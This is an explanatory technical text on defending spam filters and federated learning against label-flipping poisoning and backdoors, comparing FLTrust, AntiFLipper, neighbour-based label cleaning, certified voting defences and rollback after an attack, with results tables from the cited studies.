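In federated learning, the server can't count labels because it receives only the participants' updates to the model, and a hostile participant can scale up its update until it outweighs everyone else's. Several rules limit such updates without trusted data. For each of the model's weights, the median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum uses only the update that is closest to its neighbours.

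Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that these rules fail because the server has no independent basis for deciding which updates to believe. They give the server a trusted reference set of about 100 samples. In each round:

1. The participants and the server all start from the current model. Each participant trains on its own data and the server trains on the trusted samples.
2. The server gives each participant's update a trust score, the cosine of the angle between that update and its own. The score is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative scores become 0.
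3. The server rescales every update to the length of its own, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

For example, if two honest participants score 0.8 and 0.6 and a hostile one scores −0.5, their weights are 57, 43 and 0 per cent. A slow attacker would get more weight, because an update from mostly correct labels points mostly in the right direction. If it scored 0.4 instead of −0.5, it would get 22 per cent.

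The table shows the error on the photographs of CIFAR-10 when 20 of 100 participants changed all their labels according to a fixed scheme.

| How the server combines updates | Error without attack | Error with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 27% |
| Median | 25% | 45% |
| Krum | 54% | 56% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% |

The plain average did better here than the three rules meant to improve on it. Participants had different mixes of classes, so honest updates differed a lot, and these rules threw away useful information even when nobody attacked.

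In a test on handwritten digits, hostile participants planted a backdoor and multiplied their updates by 100. The error was 5 per cent with FLTrust but 94 per cent when its rescaling step was removed. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust. Under that attack, the model stayed about as accurate as without an attack when 40 to 60 per cent of participants were hostile, depending on the data.

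Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust also worked in the circles and donuts experiment when three participants were hostile, reducing the share of circles classified as donuts from 12.6 to 0.8 per cent. It gave no protection when all ten participants were hostile.

None of these tests used an attack that grew slowly, but there is a theoretical reason to expect FLTrust to resist one. The server recalculates its own update from the current model in every round, so if the model has drifted away from the trusted labels, that update points back toward them. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the model's long-run distance from the best possible model, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But the proof requires a training problem with a single optimum, which neural networks generally don't have. The limit also gets looser as the model gets more weights, so with 100 trusted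 samples it may be too loose to be useful for a large network.

The proof also assumes that honest data and trusted samples come from the same unchanging distribution. If customers start to welcome newsletters that the trusted set still labels as spam, FLTrust will give less weight to honest updates about newsletters. Cao and colleagues tested unbalanced trusted samples but not outdated ones. On handwritten digits, the error under attack was at most 8 per cent when 40 per cent of the trusted samples came from one of the ten classes. When that share was 80 per cent, the error was 25 per cent with flipped labels and 90 per cent under the attack designed for FLTrust.

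The company therefore has to renew its trusted samples, and FLTrust may fail if an attacker can influence the new ones. Paying staff to label 100 messages is cheap and avoids taking the new labels from customers, which would make the slow attack possible again.

### A defence that needs no trusted samples

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed specifically against flipped labels. Software on each participant's device measures how often the shared model agrees with the participant's own labels, and sends this rate to the server along with the usual update. As long as honest data dominate the training, the model should agree less with flipped labels than with correct ones.

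The server compares each participant's number with the average. It raises or lowers the participant's trust score by a tenth of the squared difference, then rescales all scores so that they add up to 1. The scores determine how much each participant's update counts. The server permanently removes any participant whose score has been below a threshold in six rounds.

In the tests, 40 per cent of participants swapped the labels of five pairs of classes. The server excluded all of them and no honest participants, within 11 rounds for handwritten digits and 18 for CIFAR-10. When participants had different mixes of photographs, mean accuracy over training was 68 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for plain averaging. Measuring agreement added an estimated 11 per cent to the computation on each device, or about 1 per cent if the device used a tenth of its data.

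Rahman and colleagues also varied the timing of the attack. Accuracy stayed near 97 per cent on digits and between 70 and 73 per cent on photographs, whether it began halfway through training or occurred only once every 15 rounds. They don't report a test in which participants flipped only some of their labels, and they acknowledge that they have not established a limit on the harm this could do.

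Their formula suggests that a slow attacker could last a long time. Suppose 40 of 100 participants are hostile, all honest participants report the same agreement, and the model disagrees with every flipped label.

| Share of its own labels a hostile participant flips | Rounds until its score falls below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 29 |
| 5% | about 114 |
| 1% | about 2,800 |

An attacker who flips half as many labels lasts four times as long because the server squares the difference. The tests on digits ran for only 200 rounds.

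The defence also works only if participants cannot falsify the number they send, since a hostile one could report the average. Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software or hardware prevents this. It also has trouble with honest customers whose tastes change before everyone else's. They disagree with the model, as attackers do, and their count of low-trust rounds never goes back to zero.

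### Removing suspicious labels

A company that can see its training data can look for wrong labels directly. One method compares each message with the 20 messages most similar to it, and removes the message if most of those 20 have a different label. This method works well when the spammer flips 2.5 per cent of spam labels at random, because nearly all of the messages similar to a flipped one still have the correct label.

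Checking each label against those of neighbouring messages can fail if the flips are concentrated. Suppose the spammer flips the labels of 500 of the 800 messages in the window that belong to one kind of spam. Most neighbours now have the wrong label, so the check may remove the 300 correct labels instead of the flipped ones.

The same rule delays the model's response to real change. If all customers begin to welcome newsletters on the same day, old labels outnumber the new ones at first, so the company removes the newly labeled messages. Even if it keeps the removed messages for comparison, the new labels don't become the majority in a four-week window until the third week. An attacker who relabels nearly every message of one kind would have to wait just as long.

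The result also depends on how the company measures similarity. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied this with backdoors that an attacker installs by changing only labels. The attacker flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and used a faint wave pattern as the trigger. This one-off attack leaves most ordinary pictures correctly classified, so the results apply only indirectly to gradual label flipping.

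Dey and Islam applied the same neighbour check to three descriptions of the images. They measured how often it ranked a flipped image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For an attack that turned dogs into cats, the results were:

- 55 per cent with descriptions from a network trained on the flipped labels
- 97 per cent with descriptions from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen these labels
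- 99.5 per cent with descriptions from the first type of network, trained on correct labels

A network trained on flipped labels represents the mislabeled dogs as similar to cats, which hides the flipping. The result with correct labels shows that the flipped labels cause this, not the type of network. However, a company that had correct labels wouldn't need the check.

They then removed suspicious images, retrained the network and measured how often the backdoor still worked. The table compares two defences. SPECTRE, an established method, searches the poisoned network's own representations of the images. The other uses DINOv2 to flag images that are closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own.

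| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The last figure slightly overstates what remains of the attack, because even a network trained on correct labels classifies about 6 per cent of the dogs with the pattern as cats. Compared with training the network once, the check with class averages took 8 per cent more time, and SPECTRE took twice as long because it needs a poisoned network to examine.

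Retraining mattered because a method that is better at finding flipped labels can still leave a worse model. On the dog images, Confident Learning, a well-known method, was slightly better than class averages at ranking flipped images by the same measure. But when the model was retrained after each method had removed the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67 per cent of the time with Confident Learning and 26 per cent with class averages.

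An attacker who knew about the class-average check could often avoid it. When the attacker chose flips to evade this check, it found 1.4 per cent of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5 per cent. In a further test with retraining, one check caught 45 per cent of such flips and the other 28 per cent, yet the backdoor worked about equally often afterwards.

The study used one image dataset, and DINOv2 had learned from web images that probably resembled those in it. Dey and Islam warn that the method may work less well on medical scans or satellite images.

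### Guarantees from voting

Unlike the defences described so far, a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a proof by assigning each training sample to exactly one of many models. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so an attacker can't change which model gets other people's samples. The models classify each message by voting.

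Suppose 101 models vote on a message, 70 for "spam" and 31 for "legitimate". Each flipped label affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 flips, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 for "spam". After 20, it could be 50 to 51, which would change the answer to "legitimate".

The guarantee of 19 also covers attackers who add or delete messages. An attacker who changes the content of a message might affect two models, the one that loses the old version and the one that gets the new version, so the guarantee then covers only nine changed messages.

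Using more models allows larger guarantees, because the majority vote can withstand changes to at most about half of them. But each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off with two versions of their method. The general version covers added and deleted samples. The other covers only flipped labels, and lets every model learn from all the samples while seeing the labels of only its own part. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that the predictions for at least half of the test images are guaranteed to withstand.

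| Data | Version | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | General | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | Labels only | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | General | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | General | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, the general version loses a lot of accuracy for a very small guarantee. The label-only version is much more practical, but its guarantee holds only if the company can trust everything except the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the samples themselves.

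The largest guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers 0.8 per cent of the training labels. The spammer in the running example exceeds that by flipping 500 of the 40,000 labels in the window, or 1.25 per cent. The attack could still fail, because the guarantee is calculated as if every flip changed a vote. On the easier task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a special version of the method guaranteed that every correct answer would stay correct after 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. That is close to half, the point at which correct labels are no longer the majority.

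Later work improved this method but kept its basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each sample in several models. Another approach, described in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), trains the models on random subsets and gives guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

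Other defences may not do much better than voting. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn from as few samples as possible, but this result depends on an unproven conjecture. Dey and Islam mention recent work on training models to withstand flipped labels and on exact guarantees for some types of network.

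### Why a guarantee runs out

A guarantee that holds for up to 19 flips limits the total, regardless of how quickly they arrive. If a spammer flips one label a day and the company keeps all its data, the guarantee no longer applies on day 20. Someone checking each day separately would see one flip, far below the limit.

With a four-week window, the number of flips in the data stops growing at 28, but the guarantee lasts indefinitely only if no window contains more than 19. Shortening the window to 19 days would meet that limit, but each model would have about a third less data and the votes would probably be closer. A message with a vote of 55 to 46 can withstand only four flips.

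The calculation also requires the company to train all 101 models from scratch on the current window. If it keeps adjusting the old models instead, a flipped label can still affect them after it has left the window, so the company has to count every flip since the models were last known to be clean.

Capping the number of labels each account can contribute makes the guarantee easier to interpret. If the cap is two labels a week, each account has at most eight in the window. A guarantee that holds for up to 19 flipped labels therefore covers two hostile accounts but not three.

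*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) divides the data by time instead. If each model learns from a different week, an attack that began *t* weeks ago can affect only the last *t* models, no matter how many labels the attacker flipped. If 101 weekly models vote 70 to 31, no attack that began within the last 19 weeks can change the answer. The paper proves a similar guarantee for attacks that began earlier but lasted only a limited time.

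This defense protects well against an attacker who controls a huge amount of data for a short time, but not against one who keeps flipping labels for a long time. The guarantee depends on how many weeks the attack lasts, not on how many labels are flipped each week. The company also needs reliable dates for its data, because an attacker who could insert labels into old data would affect the old models too.

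The filter can be very slow to adapt to real change. If customers begin to welcome newsletters and all the old models vote against them, the filter needs 51 new models to change its answer, which takes almost a year. With five weekly models it needs only three weeks, but an attacker could also change its answer in three weeks, because even a unanimous vote withstands only two weeks of attack.

### Going back to an earlier model

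Once a company discovers an attack, it has to undo the effects. Restoring last week's filter won't do this if the poisoning began a month ago. If the company retrains weekly and discovers the attack just after the fourth poisoned retraining, last week's filter has already been through three.

| Filter | Flipped labels in its training data |
|---|---|
| Current | 500 |
| One week old | 300 |
| Two weeks old | 150 |
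| Three weeks old | 50 |
| Four weeks old | 0 |

Only the filter from four weeks ago is clean, so a company that keeps just the current filter and the three before it has no clean version to restore.

After restoring the right filter, the company also has to remove the flipped labels from its data before it retrains. Otherwise, the window would still contain 450 of them at the next retraining, even if the spammer had already stopped.

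A company can repair its spam filter much more easily after a slow attack if it has recorded which account supplied each label and when. It can then remove everything from the spammer's accounts and retrain on the rest, which keeps what the filter has learned from honest customers in the past month. Without such records, the company may have to discard all labels from the four weeks of the attack and retrain on archived data from before it. A company that deletes messages after four weeks doesn't have that data.

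If the model labels some of its own training data, removing the attacker's samples doesn't remove every error, because the poisoned model may have given wrong labels to honest samples. The company should also discard the labels that the model assigned during the attack and have the restored model or a person relabel those samples.

Often nobody knows when the attack began. Testing earlier versions of the filter on verified messages may not reveal this, because early flips change so few answers. Checking the labels is more sensitive. Staff can take 300 random messages labelled "legitimate" from each week, starting with the latest, and look for spam. If honest customers make no mistakes, this is very likely to find at least one of the 50 labels flipped in the attack's first week.

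An attacker who began with only ten flips a week would escape the same check more than half the time. The attack may therefore have started before the earliest week in which the check finds a wrong label, so the company should restore a filter from some weeks before that. If it doesn't go back far enough, the restored filter will still have been trained on some of the flipped labels. Each extra week it goes back removes some of what the filter learned about real changes in customers' mail, but the company can recover this by retraining on later messages whose labels staff have verified.
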